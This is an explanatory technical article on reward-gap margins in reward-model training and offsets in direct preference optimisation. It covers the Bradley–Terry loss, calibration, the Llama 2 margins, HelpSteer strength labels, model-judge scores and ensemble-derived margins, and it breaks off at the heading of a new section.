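# Margins in reward-model training and offsets in direct preference optimisation

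## Reward models, direct preference optimisation and the size of a reward gap

Language models usually learn from human preferences in the last stage of training. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they like better, and training converts many such choices into a reward, a number that should be higher for the response people would prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to produce these numbers and then train the language model to earn high ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the separate model and trains the language model directly on the choices. In both methods, the preference loss for a pair of responses depends only on the difference between their rewards.

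A margin, called an offset in DPO, is a number that developers subtract from the difference between the two responses' rewards, so that the preferred response has to lead by a set amount before the loss becomes low. Some responses are far better than their rivals and others only slightly better, but a record of choices alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Whether subtracting a margin is the right remedy depends on what the difference in rewards measures before the subtraction.

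### From choices to a loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, the winner, which somebody preferred, and the loser. A reward model takes the prompt and one response and outputs a single number. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers typically build it from a language model by adding a small layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the response into a score.

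The data contain choices and no scores, so training needs a rule that links the two. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 as a method for ranking items from paired comparisons. Each item has a positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers one item to another is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength is the exponential of a reward r, then for a winner w and a loser l

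P(w preferred to l) = exp(r(w)) / (exp(r(w)) + exp(r(l))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(w) − r(l)))) = σ(gap).

The second step divides top and bottom by exp(r(w)). The reward gap is r(w) − r(l), and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training then looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

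loss = −log σ(gap).

| Reward gap | Share preferring the winner | Loss | Push towards a wider gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1.10 | 75% | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 2.20 | 90% | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a gap of 1.10 corresponds to odds of three to one and a gap of 2.20 to nine to one. The last column gives the slope of the loss, 1 − σ(gap), which determines how strongly a training step pushes the two rewards apart. The slope shrinks as the gap widens but never reaches zero.

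Adding the same number to both answers' rewards leaves the gap unchanged, even if that number differs from prompt to prompt. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues call reward functions that differ only in this way equivalent and prove that they imply the same preference probabilities and the same best language model. A reward of 7 is therefore meaningful only relative to other rewards for the same prompt. Comparisons within each prompt also don't determine whether a good answer to one question deserves a higher reward than a good answer to another.

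The scale of the rewards affects the predicted preferences. Doubling every reward turns a predicted share of 75% into 90%, so the logistic function gives the reward gap a fixed unit. A margin of 1 is a gap that, in a plain Bradley–Terry model, corresponds to 73% of people preferring the higher-reward response.

### Why binary labels produce gaps of different sizes

Trained reward models produce small gaps for some pairs and large ones for others, even though each label records only which response won. This is partly because people disagree. Suppose 100 people judge the same pair and 75 choose response A. The average loss for a gap g in favour of A is −0.75 log σ(g) − 0.25 log σ(−g), which is lowest when σ(g) = 0.75, at g ≈ 1.10. Widening the gap further would increase the loss on the 25 dissenting labels by more than it would reduce it on the other 75.

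Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give the assumptions needed for this to recover a real quantity. Each response must have a fixed utility, to which each annotator adds a personal bias, and the annotator must pick the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution for every prompt and pair, the Bradley–Terry formula follows exactly. If it follows a standard Gaussian distribution instead, the same 75–25 vote would imply a gap of 0.67.

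On this reading, a gap measures how widely people share a preference, and it matches preference strength only if the spread of biases is the same everywhere. That seems doubtful even in ordinary cases. If two summaries are identical except that one misspells a name, nearly everybody will choose the clean one, which gives a large gap, but hardly anybody will call it much better. Two well-written essays that take opposite sides may split their readers evenly, which gives a gap of zero, even though readers on both sides feel strongly. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) make this objection to plain DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, arguing that the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of a preference but not its extent.

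Most preference data do not contain 100 votes per pair. Sun and colleagues describe the typical case as one in which each response appears in a single comparison, so N responses give N/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each response would take at least on the order of N log N. (Chatbot Arena, a service that ranks chatbots by public vote, had more than 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models.) Reward models can be trained on so few comparisons because they compute the score from features of the text, so votes on similar pairs can replace repeated votes on one pair. If responses with a worked example beat responses without one in 75 of 100 different pairs, and the model can detect no other difference, it will learn a gap of 1.10 for all of them. Sun and colleagues prove that the preference probabilities of a suitable neural network approach the true ones as the data grow, provided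 that the true rewards vary smoothly with the features and training comes close enough to the best fit.

This balance can fail if the model has enough features to rank every training pair correctly, which makes the data separable. No dissenting labels then limit the gaps, and scaling up all the rewards always lowers the loss. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) analysed this case for linear models trained by gradient descent. The loss has no minimum at any finite setting, and every gap grows without limit, but only logarithmically in the number of steps. Going from a thousand steps to a million adds about 7 to the gaps of the closest pairs. The theorem applies to a reward that is linear in fixed features, not to a large network whose features change during training.

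Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) reach a similar result for DPO with a different argument in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They assume that each pair has one label, that no response occurs in two pairs, and that the model can set the probability of each response separately. Under these assumptions, every optimal solution has infinite reward gaps. They concede that the set-up is simplistic but think it is closer to practice than it looks, since models have billions of parameters and most pairs have only one label or a few. Developers rarely train to that limit. According to Lambert, they most commonly train reward models for a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting. The size of a gap therefore depends partly on when training stopped, which is unrelated to what people think of the responses.

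### Direct preference optimisation

The second stage of RLHF trains the language model to earn reward without drifting far from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before preference training. Write π for the model in training and π₀ for the reference model. For each prompt x, training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the response y comes from π. The term KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) and grows as the two models come apart. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away, so a higher β holds the model closer to the reference.

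The solution takes one rearrangement, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, sets out. Put both terms under one average and the objective becomes

−β KL(π ‖ q) + β log Z(x), where q(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities in q add up to one. A divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best model is q itself: the reference model with its probabilities tilted towards high reward. Taking logarithms gives the reward in terms of that model:

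r(x, y) = β log(q(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x), which runs over all possible responses. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only their difference, so it drops out. Rafailov and colleagues put the model in training in the place of q and arrived at the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(w | x) / π₀(w | x)) − β log(π(l | x) / π₀(l | x))).

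The quantity β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) is the implicit reward. It is positive for responses that training has made more probable and negative for those it has made less probable. The loss is still −log σ(gap), but the gap is now between implicit rewards.

β sets how large a change in probability corresponds to a given reward gap. With β at 0.5, a gap of 1.10 requires the probability of the winner relative to the loser to rise ninefold from its value under the reference model. With β at 0.1, the same gap requires a rise of about 59,000-fold. Across 200 tokens, this takes a change of only about 6% per token, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The same subtracted offset therefore requires very different changes in the model depending on β.

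The equivalence with RLHF has limits. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) states the exact link between reward and model for tabular policies, which have a separate parameter for every prompt and response, unlike any real language model. The gap also constrains only the relative change in the two probabilities, so the winner can become less probable during training as long as the loser falls faster. The two kinds of reward can also differ in quality. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reports lower validation accuracy for DPO's implicit reward than for an ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs in the same order.

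### Ranking accuracy and calibration

Ranking accuracy is the share of held-out pairs (those not used in training) in which the preferred response gets the higher reward, so it depends only on the sign of the reward gap. Calibration also depends on the gap's size, because the preference probability σ(gap) should match the share of people who prefer the higher-reward response. For example, σ(1.10) ≈ 0.75, so among pairs with a gap near 1.10, about three in four labels should favour the response with the higher reward.

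A reward model can rank responses perfectly and still be badly calibrated. For three pairs in which 60%, 75% and 90% of people prefer response A, calibrated reward gaps would be 0.41, 1.10 and 2.20. Multiplying the reward by five still ranks the majority's choice higher in every pair, but the implied shares become 88%, 99.6% and 99.998%. If each pair in the test set is labelled by one random person, both versions score 75% on average, and no ranking test can distinguish them.

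How much the size of a reward gap matters depends on how the reward is used. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to order responses correctly, since any increasing transformation of the true reward identifies the same best response. That is right when the reward is used to pick the best of several candidates. It is less convincing for RLHF with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, because the solution depends on r/β, where β is the penalty's weight. A reward five times too large has the same effect as a β five times too small, and the model moves further from the reference than its developers intended.

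Reward models vary in how well calibrated they are. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) plots the accuracy of Anthropic's reward models against the size of the reward gap and compares the result with the Bradley–Terry curve. Models trained on helpfulness data alone followed the curve very closely. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident, with gaps too small for their accuracy, and calibration worsened at high rewards. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) addresses the opposite risk, overconfidence, in openly available reward models. It sorts the predictions into bins and replaces each with the share of wins observed in its bin, which brought predictions closer to the observed shares on two datasets.

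### The margin and its origins

The margin loss changes one thing:

loss = −log σ(r(w) − r(l) − m).

Training with a margin subtracts m from the reward gap before applying the logistic function. When m is 1.10, a pair with a gap of 1.10 has the same loss, 0.69, and the same gradient with respect to the gap as a tied pair with no margin. Meta used such a margin to train the Llama 2 reward models, and Amini and colleagues made the same subtraction in the DPO loss, calling the subtracted term an offset.

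In the literature, "reward margin" usually means the learned gap r(w) − r(l), with nothing subtracted. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) uses the term in this sense, as does Lambert in advising readers to check whether the reward margin grows during training. This is a measure of the learned rewards, so its growth does not indicate whether the loss contains a margin.

Margins are older than language models. A support vector machine, the standard large-margin classifier, looks for the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The 1 is an arbitrary unit because the method keeps the weights small. The reward-model loss doesn't limit the size of the weights, so on separable data a model can meet any margin by scaling up its rewards. Soudry and colleagues show that the plain logistic loss already drives a linear model towards the direction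 of the support vector machine's solution. Subtracting the same margin from every pair's reward gap preserves the conditions of their theorem, so it doesn't change the final direction in that setting.

Margins that vary with the example came from structured prediction, where a model outputs a whole sequence of labels and some wrong sequences are worse than others. Taskar, Guestrin and Koller had required larger margins over costlier errors in 2003. Gimpel and Smith (2010), in *Softmax-Margin CRFs*, carried the idea over to probabilistic models by adding the cost of each wrong output to its score inside the likelihood, generalising a method from speech recognition. With only two possible outputs, and s for the score, their objective reduces to

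−s(w) + log(exp(s(w)) + exp(s(l) + cost)) = −log σ(s(w) − s(l) − cost),

which is the margin loss with the cost as m. Amini and colleagues point out one difference: a cost cannot be negative, whereas an offset can.

Gimpel and Smith tested the method on finding names of people, places and organisations in news text. It scored 85.84 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, against 85.46 for plain likelihood training. The improvement was statistically significant but small, and several other methods that used the cost function did about as well. The cost function counted the labels that differed from the correct answer. A preference pair has no correct answer, so a figure for how much better the winner is has to come from another source, most directly the people who made the choice.

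## Collecting labels of how strong a preference is

The simplest way to measure how strong a preference is is to ask annotators, after they choose a response, how much better it is. Developers can then convert the answer into a margin. Other developers have annotators or a language model rate each response separately, then subtract one rating from the other. Some infer strength from how fast annotators decided or how many of them agreed, and some use the difference between the scores that reward models they have already trained give the two responses. These methods can give quite different numbers for the same pair.

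### Grading the comparison

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, describe how Meta collected graded comparisons for its chat models. Annotators wrote a prompt, saw responses from two model variants and had to choose one. They then labelled their choice "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". An annotator could use the last label either when certain that two responses were nearly equal or when they had no idea which was better.

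Meta gathered about 1.4 million comparisons this way in 14 weekly batches. Over time, the share of "negligibly better / unsure" labels rose sharply and the share of "significantly better" labels fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to the models improving from batch to batch, which left annotators choosing between two good responses. The mix of labels therefore depends on which models wrote the responses, so a fixed table of margins would produce smaller margins on average in the last batch than in the first.

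Meta's annotators agreed with one another more often on pairs labelled as more distinct. Its final helpfulness reward model was also more accurate on these pairs. On held-out helpfulness data, where guessing would score 50%, the model picked the annotator's choice in 80.7% of pairs labelled "significantly better", 67.5% of those labelled "better", 60.9% of those labelled "slightly better" and 54.7% of those in the lowest category.

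NVIDIA's public HelpSteer datasets have several annotators for each pair. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) asked three to five people to rate each pair in the second dataset on a scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to +3 (response 2 is much better), with 2 for "better" and 1 for "slightly better" on either side. The scale had no zero, so that annotators would look harder for small differences. To produce a single label, the researchers kept the three annotations closest to one another, discarded the pair if those three spanned more than two points, and rounded the mean. For example, annotations of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, which rounds to 0. Zeros made up 22% of the resulting labels, "slightly better" about 33%, and the two stronger grades together about 45%. The researchers used only the non-zero labels for training.

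Before this filtering, agreement was moderate. Wang and colleagues measured it with quadratic-weighted Cohen's κ, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. κ was 0.489 for the raw annotations, 0.843 after filtering and 0.878 after they also removed the zeros. Discarding the annotations that disagree most will raise κ however careful the annotators were, so 0.489 is the better guide to how well people agree on which response is better and by how much.

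The filter also ensures that every non-zero label comes from retained annotations that all favour the same response. Three annotations within two points of one another can fall on both sides of zero only if each is −1 or 1, and these always round to a label of 0. A plain Bradley–Terry model learns the size of a gap from dissenting votes. Pairs with non-zero labels retain none, so the strength label is their only direct information on size.

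*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied the same scale and filter to 40,476 pairs, with more than 6,400 annotators. It reports a κ of 0.890 after filtering, ranging from 0.857 for multilingual prompts to 0.897 for coding. The labels have very different distributions.

| Data | Annotation company | Source of prompts | Where labels cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Near 0 |
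| HelpSteer3, general and STEM | Scale AI | WildChat | Near −2 and +2 |
| HelpSteer3, code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Near −2 and +2 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | Near 0 |

The HelpSteer3 paper suggests that Scale AI may train its annotators, explicitly or not, to give stronger judgements, or that the older ShareGPT prompts may be easier, so that models differ less on them. Neither reason explains every row, since Scale AI also labelled HelpSteer2 and the coding prompts also came from ShareGPT. Any fixed conversion from labels to margins would still give the coding pairs larger margins on average than the multilingual ones, although nobody has shown that people care more about differences between answers to coding questions.

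Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested whether stronger HelpSteer3 labels are more reproducible. They held out one annotator's vote, kept the cases in which the others agreed on the direction, and checked whether the held-out vote matched. It did in 96.35% of cases where the others' average strength was at most 1.5, and in all cases above that. The 100% agreement is probably an artefact of the filtering. The audit had 7,165 votes from 2,467 pairs, just under three per pair, which suggests that it used the annotations that survived the filter. If two of those votes favour the same response with an average strength above 1.5, a third vote for the other response would be more than two points away from at least one of them, and the filter would have removed the pair. Khorasani and colleagues conclude only that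 the labels are relevant, and do not take the result as evidence that the grades are equally spaced or calibrated.

### Subtracting two ratings

Rating responses one at a time takes fewer labels than comparing them in pairs, because rating four responses gives the differences for all six pairs. According to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI's project first asked labellers for ratings from 1 to 10, which at best give more information per label than a choice does, but the researchers found it hard to judge how well the labellers were doing. In later work on summarisation, annotators rated individual summaries from 1 to 7 as well as comparing them, so two ratings can differ by up to 6.

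HelpSteer2 allows a direct test of whether subtracting one response's rating from the other's gives the strength of a preference, because its annotators rated the helpfulness of both responses on a five-point scale before comparing them. The rating difference and the comparison label had a correlation of 0.90. 93.4% of the strong preferences had a rating difference of 3 or 4, and 58.0% of the slight preferences had a difference of 1. Some of this agreement may come from annotators wanting their comparison to match the ratings they had just given.

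Subtracting ratings also loses information. When both responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A margin based on the ratings would be zero for all of these pairs, and the ratings wouldn't show which response annotators preferred. Wang and colleagues found in early experiments that preferences derived from rating differences were comparatively poor training data for Bradley–Terry reward models.

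Another problem is that annotators use the same scale differently. Suppose two annotators rate three responses, A, B and C, and both think A is best and C worst. One uses the whole scale, while the other avoids its ends. A developer uses the difference in ratings as the margin, and the reward model's scores for A and B currently differ by 1.5.

| | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
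| Ratings of A, B and C | 5, 3, 1 | 4, 3, 2 |
| Margin for A over B | 2 | 1 |
| Loss at a gap of 1.5 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Push towards a wider gap | 0.62 | 0.38 |

The two annotators may well hold exactly the same opinion of A and B, yet the model's gap is 0.5 below the first annotator's margin and already above the second's. Training with the first margin therefore pushes strongly towards a wider gap.

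The developer could correct for this by subtracting each annotator's mean rating and dividing by their standard deviation. Both sets of ratings would become 1, 0 and −1, and the margins would be equal. But the developer can't tell from the ratings whether the second annotator really does find the three responses closer together. If so, the correction erases a true difference in preference strength.

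Graded comparisons have a milder form of the same fault. Annotators no longer need to agree on what deserves a 4, but they still need to agree on what "much better" means. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) argue that people find it hard to give any such rating reliably, and propose asking them which of two preferences is stronger instead.

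### Whether comparisons are more reliable

The best-controlled evidence comes from outside language modelling. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts, five for each of three genres, judge 150 Chinese paintings. Each expert rated the paintings in their genre from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, and also compared 612 pairs of them, with ties allowed. The researchers converted each expert's ratings and comparisons into separate rankings, then measured agreement between experts using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). W averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of genre and quality. Comparisons still produced more agreement when the researchers equalised the number of judgements, so the advantage was not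 due only to each expert having made far more comparisons than ratings.

*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), a small study with eight participants, supports this. Most raters agreed completely when they compared two captioned images. When the researchers converted the raters' separate ratings into comparisons, agreement between raters ranged from 0.7 to 1.0. The conversion left out equal ratings, which favoured the ratings by removing their least informative cases. Agreement on direct comparisons was lower, at 0.8 to 1.0, when the two captions were for the same image, which is closer to comparing two responses to one prompt.

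Comparisons are also faster. *JudgmentBench* (2026) tested them against scoring with a rubric, a list of criteria that each earn points. Comparisons performed better, even though they took a median of 1.92 minutes and rubric scoring took 4.73. When two outputs were compared on a single rubric criterion, they tied about three-quarters of the time, another sign that ratings bunch together.

All three results concern the order of items, so they are a good reason to let comparisons decide which response wins, but they don't show that an annotator who says "much better" is more reliable than one who gives ratings of 5 and 2. In HelpSteer2 the filtered comparison labels had a higher κ than the helpfulness ratings (0.878 against 0.791), but the comparison figure also excludes every pair labelled zero. Ratings also have the advantage that they can fix a scale. Zhao and colleagues point out that comparisons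 give a ranking in arbitrary units, and they needed paintings on which the experts' ratings agreed to fix the scale. A margin needs such a scale because it is subtracted from a reward gap that has units.

### Scores from a model judge

Developers can avoid the cost of human annotators by having a language model produce the ratings. The best-known example is UltraFeedback, for which GPT-4 scored four responses to each prompt. The later version of the paper, *ULTRAFEEDBACK* (2024), reports more than a million pieces of GPT-4 feedback on 250,000 conversations. The original, *UltraFeedback* (2023), includes the scoring instructions. For instruction following, 1 means that a response is irrelevant, 2 that it addresses one aspect poorly, 3 that it complies partially, 4 that it complies almost fully and 5 that it complies fully. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) still uses nearly the same scale.

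Subtracting such scores treats the step from irrelevant to poor as equal to the step from almost complete to complete, although a user might barely notice one of these improvements. Chittepu and colleagues nevertheless use UltraFeedback's score differences as the "ground-truth" margins in some of their experiments, where the term means only that no better number is available for those pairs.

Tests of model judges mostly check whether the judge picks the same winner as people do. *VLFeedback* (2024), which had GPT-4V score responses about images, found that the model agreed with human annotators on 76% of general comparisons and 71% of those on adversarial prompts, close to the rate of agreement among the humans. Agreement on the winner provides little information about the size of the score gap. GPT-4V's scores for its own responses averaged 4.54, 4.60 and 4.96 out of 5 on three criteria,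 so a better response could have outscored them by less than half a point on average.

Subtraction cancels any bonus that a judge gives to every response alike, but biases that affect the two responses unequally remain. If a judge adds c points for every extra 100 words, then

score gap = quality gap + c × (words in the winner − words in the loser) / 100.

If c is 0.5, the margin is one point too large when the winner is 200 words longer. Training then requires a wider reward gap because of the extra length, and the reward model can produce that gap by learning to reward length.

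Judges have several such biases. The HelpSteer3 paper notes that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained on similar text. The order of the responses also matters in side-by-side comparisons. Wang and colleagues cite position biases of 25% to 75% for GPT-4 and Claude, against a 5.1-point difference between the two positions among their own human annotators. The judges' figures come from older models, and newer ones may do better.

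Length also affects people's preferences. *JudgmentBench* reports 300 further comparisons in which the weaker output was regenerated so that the better output was now the longer one. The paper estimates that about 66% of annotators' above-chance preference for the better output was associated with length, assuming that being longer helps the better output exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. A human preference label can therefore contain much the same error as a judge's score, though the study measured which output people chose and not how strongly they preferred it.

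### Agreement and response time

Developers can also infer how strong a preference is from how often annotators agree. If annotators agree on one pair and split on another, the first pair probably differs more in quality. OpenAI's researchers saw this pattern in their own choices for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, which were between two samples from the same model, and on about 80% of the easiest, which were between a model's summary and a human reference. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also argues that agreement depends heavily on the difference in quality.

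Agreement also depends on other things. It rose to about 95% among OpenAI's researchers when they discussed the comparisons, so much of their earlier disagreement probably came from oversight rather than differences in taste. Everyone can also agree on a difference that matters very little, such as the misspelled name in an otherwise identical summary.

Response time is easier to collect, since annotation software can record it automatically. People tend to decide faster when their preference is strong, but they also read at different speeds, and long responses take longer to read regardless of preference. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares times only within groups. Suppose that one annotator takes 4 seconds over an easy choice and 8 over a hard one, while a slower colleague takes 12 and 20. Pooling the times would make the colleague's easy choice look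 harder than both of the first annotator's choices, even though each annotator's own times are in the right order. The groups can also depend on the length of the text or the labelling session, and the method assumes only that a faster choice within a group indicates a stronger preference.

ResponseRank sorts the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest and places an artificial item with a score of zero at the end. It then trains the reward model to make this ranking probable under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer rankings. For two comparisons with reward gaps g₁ and g₂, where the first choice was the faster, the probability is

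exp(g₁) / (exp(g₁) + exp(g₂) + 1) × exp(g₂) / (exp(g₂) + 1).

The 1 in each denominator comes from the zero-score item. With gaps of 2 and 1, the loss (minus the logarithm of this probability) is 0.72. If the gaps are swapped, the loss rises to 1.53, even though the reward model still ranks both pairs correctly. For a group with only one comparison, the probability reduces to σ(g), the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability. The developer never has to decide how many units of reward "much better" corresponds to.

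In simulations with known rewards and artificial response times, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% of the data to match a plain Bradley–Terry model. Grouping was important because each group had its own random speed. A version that pooled all the times did only slightly better than Bradley–Terry, and another method that ignored the groups and converted times directly into reward gaps did worse.

On real data, the results depended on how preference strength was measured. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset of language-model responses with four annotations for each pair, and tested the reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of reward-model accuracy. Ranking pairs by how much the annotators agreed raised the score by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry. Ranking them by stated strength, which MultiPref records as "slight" or "clear", raised it by 0.6 points, which was not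 statistically significant. Ranking by response time performed poorly, perhaps because MultiPref's annotators also had to grade and justify their choices, which lengthened the recorded times.

The weak result for stated strength counts against building margins from it, but it isn't decisive. The labels were unevenly distributed, and with only two of them, ResponseRank could rank two comparisons only if one was "slight" and the other "clear". A Bradley–Terry gap is already supposed to reflect agreement, so the improvement from using agreement may come from restoring information that a single majority label discards, without the model learning anything about how much better people found the winner. Measuring agreement also requires several annotators for every pair, whereas OpenAI usually collected one label per comparison for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, in order to cover as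 many comparisons as possible.

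## Adding a margin to the reward-model loss

Developers can use a figure for how much better the winner is as the margin m in the loss −log σ(g − m), where g is the reward gap. This loss pushes the gap wider with a strength of σ(m − g).

| Reward gap | Push with m = 0 | Push with m = 1 | Push with m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
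| 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

The margin has most effect on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. At a gap of 2, the plain loss has almost stopped pushing, while a margin of 3 keeps the push about six times as strong. At a gap of −2, where the model prefers the loser, the push is already close to its maximum of 1 and a margin can add little. (A scaled loss, which multiplies a pair's loss by its preference strength, would raise the push by the same factor at every gap.)

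Ranking accuracy depends only on the sign of the gap, so further training on correctly ranked pairs can improve it only by changing how the model ranks other pairs. If the model widens the gap on a clear pair by relying more on factual correctness, it may then correctly rank other pairs where the preference depends on correctness. It could also widen the gap by relying more on length, which would harm its ranking of other pairs. Where annotators disagree, a margin makes the model learn a wider gap than their votes support.

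### Llama 2's two sets of margins

Touvron and colleagues gave each of their four preference labels a fixed margin. They tried one set of smaller margins and one of larger margins, and compared both with the plain loss on held-out helpfulness data.

| Label | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy, no margin | Accuracy, small margin | Accuracy, large margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
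| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

Accuracy rose most on the clearest pairs, by 1.6 points with the large margins. The large margins did 0.1 to 0.3 points better than the small ones on the top three labels and 0.7 points worse on the lowest. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on distinct responses matters most for improving the chat model. But as the chat model improved, their annotators found more and more pairs hard to separate.

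The overall gain of half a point is small enough to need careful interpretation. Meta held out 1,000 pairs from each of 14 weekly batches, so the test set had at most 14,000 pairs, and a single accuracy figure near 62.5% has a standard error of at least 0.4 points. All three models were tested on the same pairs, which makes the differences between them more precise than this error implies, but the comparison includes no error ranges or repeated training runs.

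The accuracies also allow a rough check on the size of the margins. A model that is right about 81% of the time on "significantly better" pairs is well calibrated if its gaps on those pairs are typically around 1.4. With a margin of 3, the loss still has half its maximum gradient at a gap of 3, which implies 95% confidence. For "better" pairs, the calibrated gap is about 0.7 and the margin is 2. The large margins therefore push the model to be more confident than its accuracy warrants, while the small margins of 1 and 2/3 stay within the range a calibrated model would reach without them.

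As expected, the margin pushed reward scores on the test set towards two extremes, and the larger margin had a stronger effect. Touvron and colleagues call this a binary split and warn that reinforcement learning algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) can be sensitive to this change. They suggest future work on calibration.

How much the split matters depends on what the developer does with the scores. Meta's first chat versions used only rejection sampling, which generates several responses and trains on the one with the highest reward, so only the order of the scores mattered. Later versions added PPO with a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the original model. Stretching the rewards then acts like lowering β, unless the developer rescales them. Rescaling can correct the overall spread, but it can't restore the relative distances between responses that the margin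 has squeezed into the same cluster.

### Why Llama 3 dropped the margin

Meta removed the margin from its next generation of reward models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that the margin improved results less as the data grew.

This statement is useful because it comes from the developers who introduced the method, but it is weak evidence. Meta did not publish accuracies with and without the margin for Llama 3, or say how much data it took for the gain to fade. The remaining gain could have been zero, or it could have been small, such as 0.2 points, and not considered worth the trouble. The statement also doesn't show that margins did harm. Meta had filtered out pairs with similar responses before training, which would have left less variation in preference strength for a margin to convey.

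A fading gain is also plausible because a larger dataset contains more conflicting votes on similar pairs, and even the plain loss learns the size of a gap from those votes. If the margin helped mainly by supplying that information early, more data would gradually make it redundant.

### An ensemble's average gap

Most preference datasets record only which response was chosen, so researchers have looked for margins that a model can compute. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful and harmless responses, with the pairs in a different order each time. They set each pair's margin to the average of the ten models' reward gaps.

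The averages varied widely. When a user asked for a singer's home address, a refusal scored 9.16 higher than a response that offered the address. Two responses that both asked a user what kind of running they had in mind differed by 0.0027. For about a quarter of the pairs the average was negative, so on average the models gave a higher score to the response that annotators had rejected, even though they had trained on those labels.

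Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the validation pairs to see what the averages measured. GPT-4 agreed with the original label in 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest averages, 54.4% of pairs with averages near zero and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest. The average gap therefore predicts well whether GPT-4 will agree with a label. The comparison is weaker evidence that the gap measures how much better the winner is, because GPT-4 only chose a response in each pair.

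A negative average makes the margin an allowance for a doubtful label. One pair had an average of −5.86. At that gap the plain loss pushes with almost full force, 0.997, to reverse the model's ranking, and a margin of −5.86 halves the push. (The formula in the paper subtracts the margin outside the logarithm, where a fixed number would have no effect on training, but the description fits the ordinary margin loss.)

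The results, which appear mostly in graphs, favour the margin only when it is combined with soft labels, which set the target probability below 1. Wang and colleagues trained models on the 10% of pairs with the highest averages. With the plain loss, the training loss fell quickly while the validation loss rose, a sign of overfitting. The margin alone helped only slightly, which they attribute to the gaps in these pairs already being large. Soft labels alone helped more, and combining them with the margin was particularly effective.

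On the full dataset, the margin improved performance but didn't prevent the model from fitting wrong labels. With both the plain loss and the margin loss, accuracy on the original validation labels peaked at around 4,500 steps and then declined, while accuracy on GPT-4's labels fluctuated. Versions that flipped or softened the doubtful labels were steadier.

The same difference appeared when Wang and colleagues used the reward models to train a chat model without a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The chat model's distance from that point rose rapidly and erratically late in training with the plain and margin versions, but steadily with the three versions that corrected labels. The ensemble seems to have been more useful for finding bad labels than for setting margins.

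### The average gap in a batch

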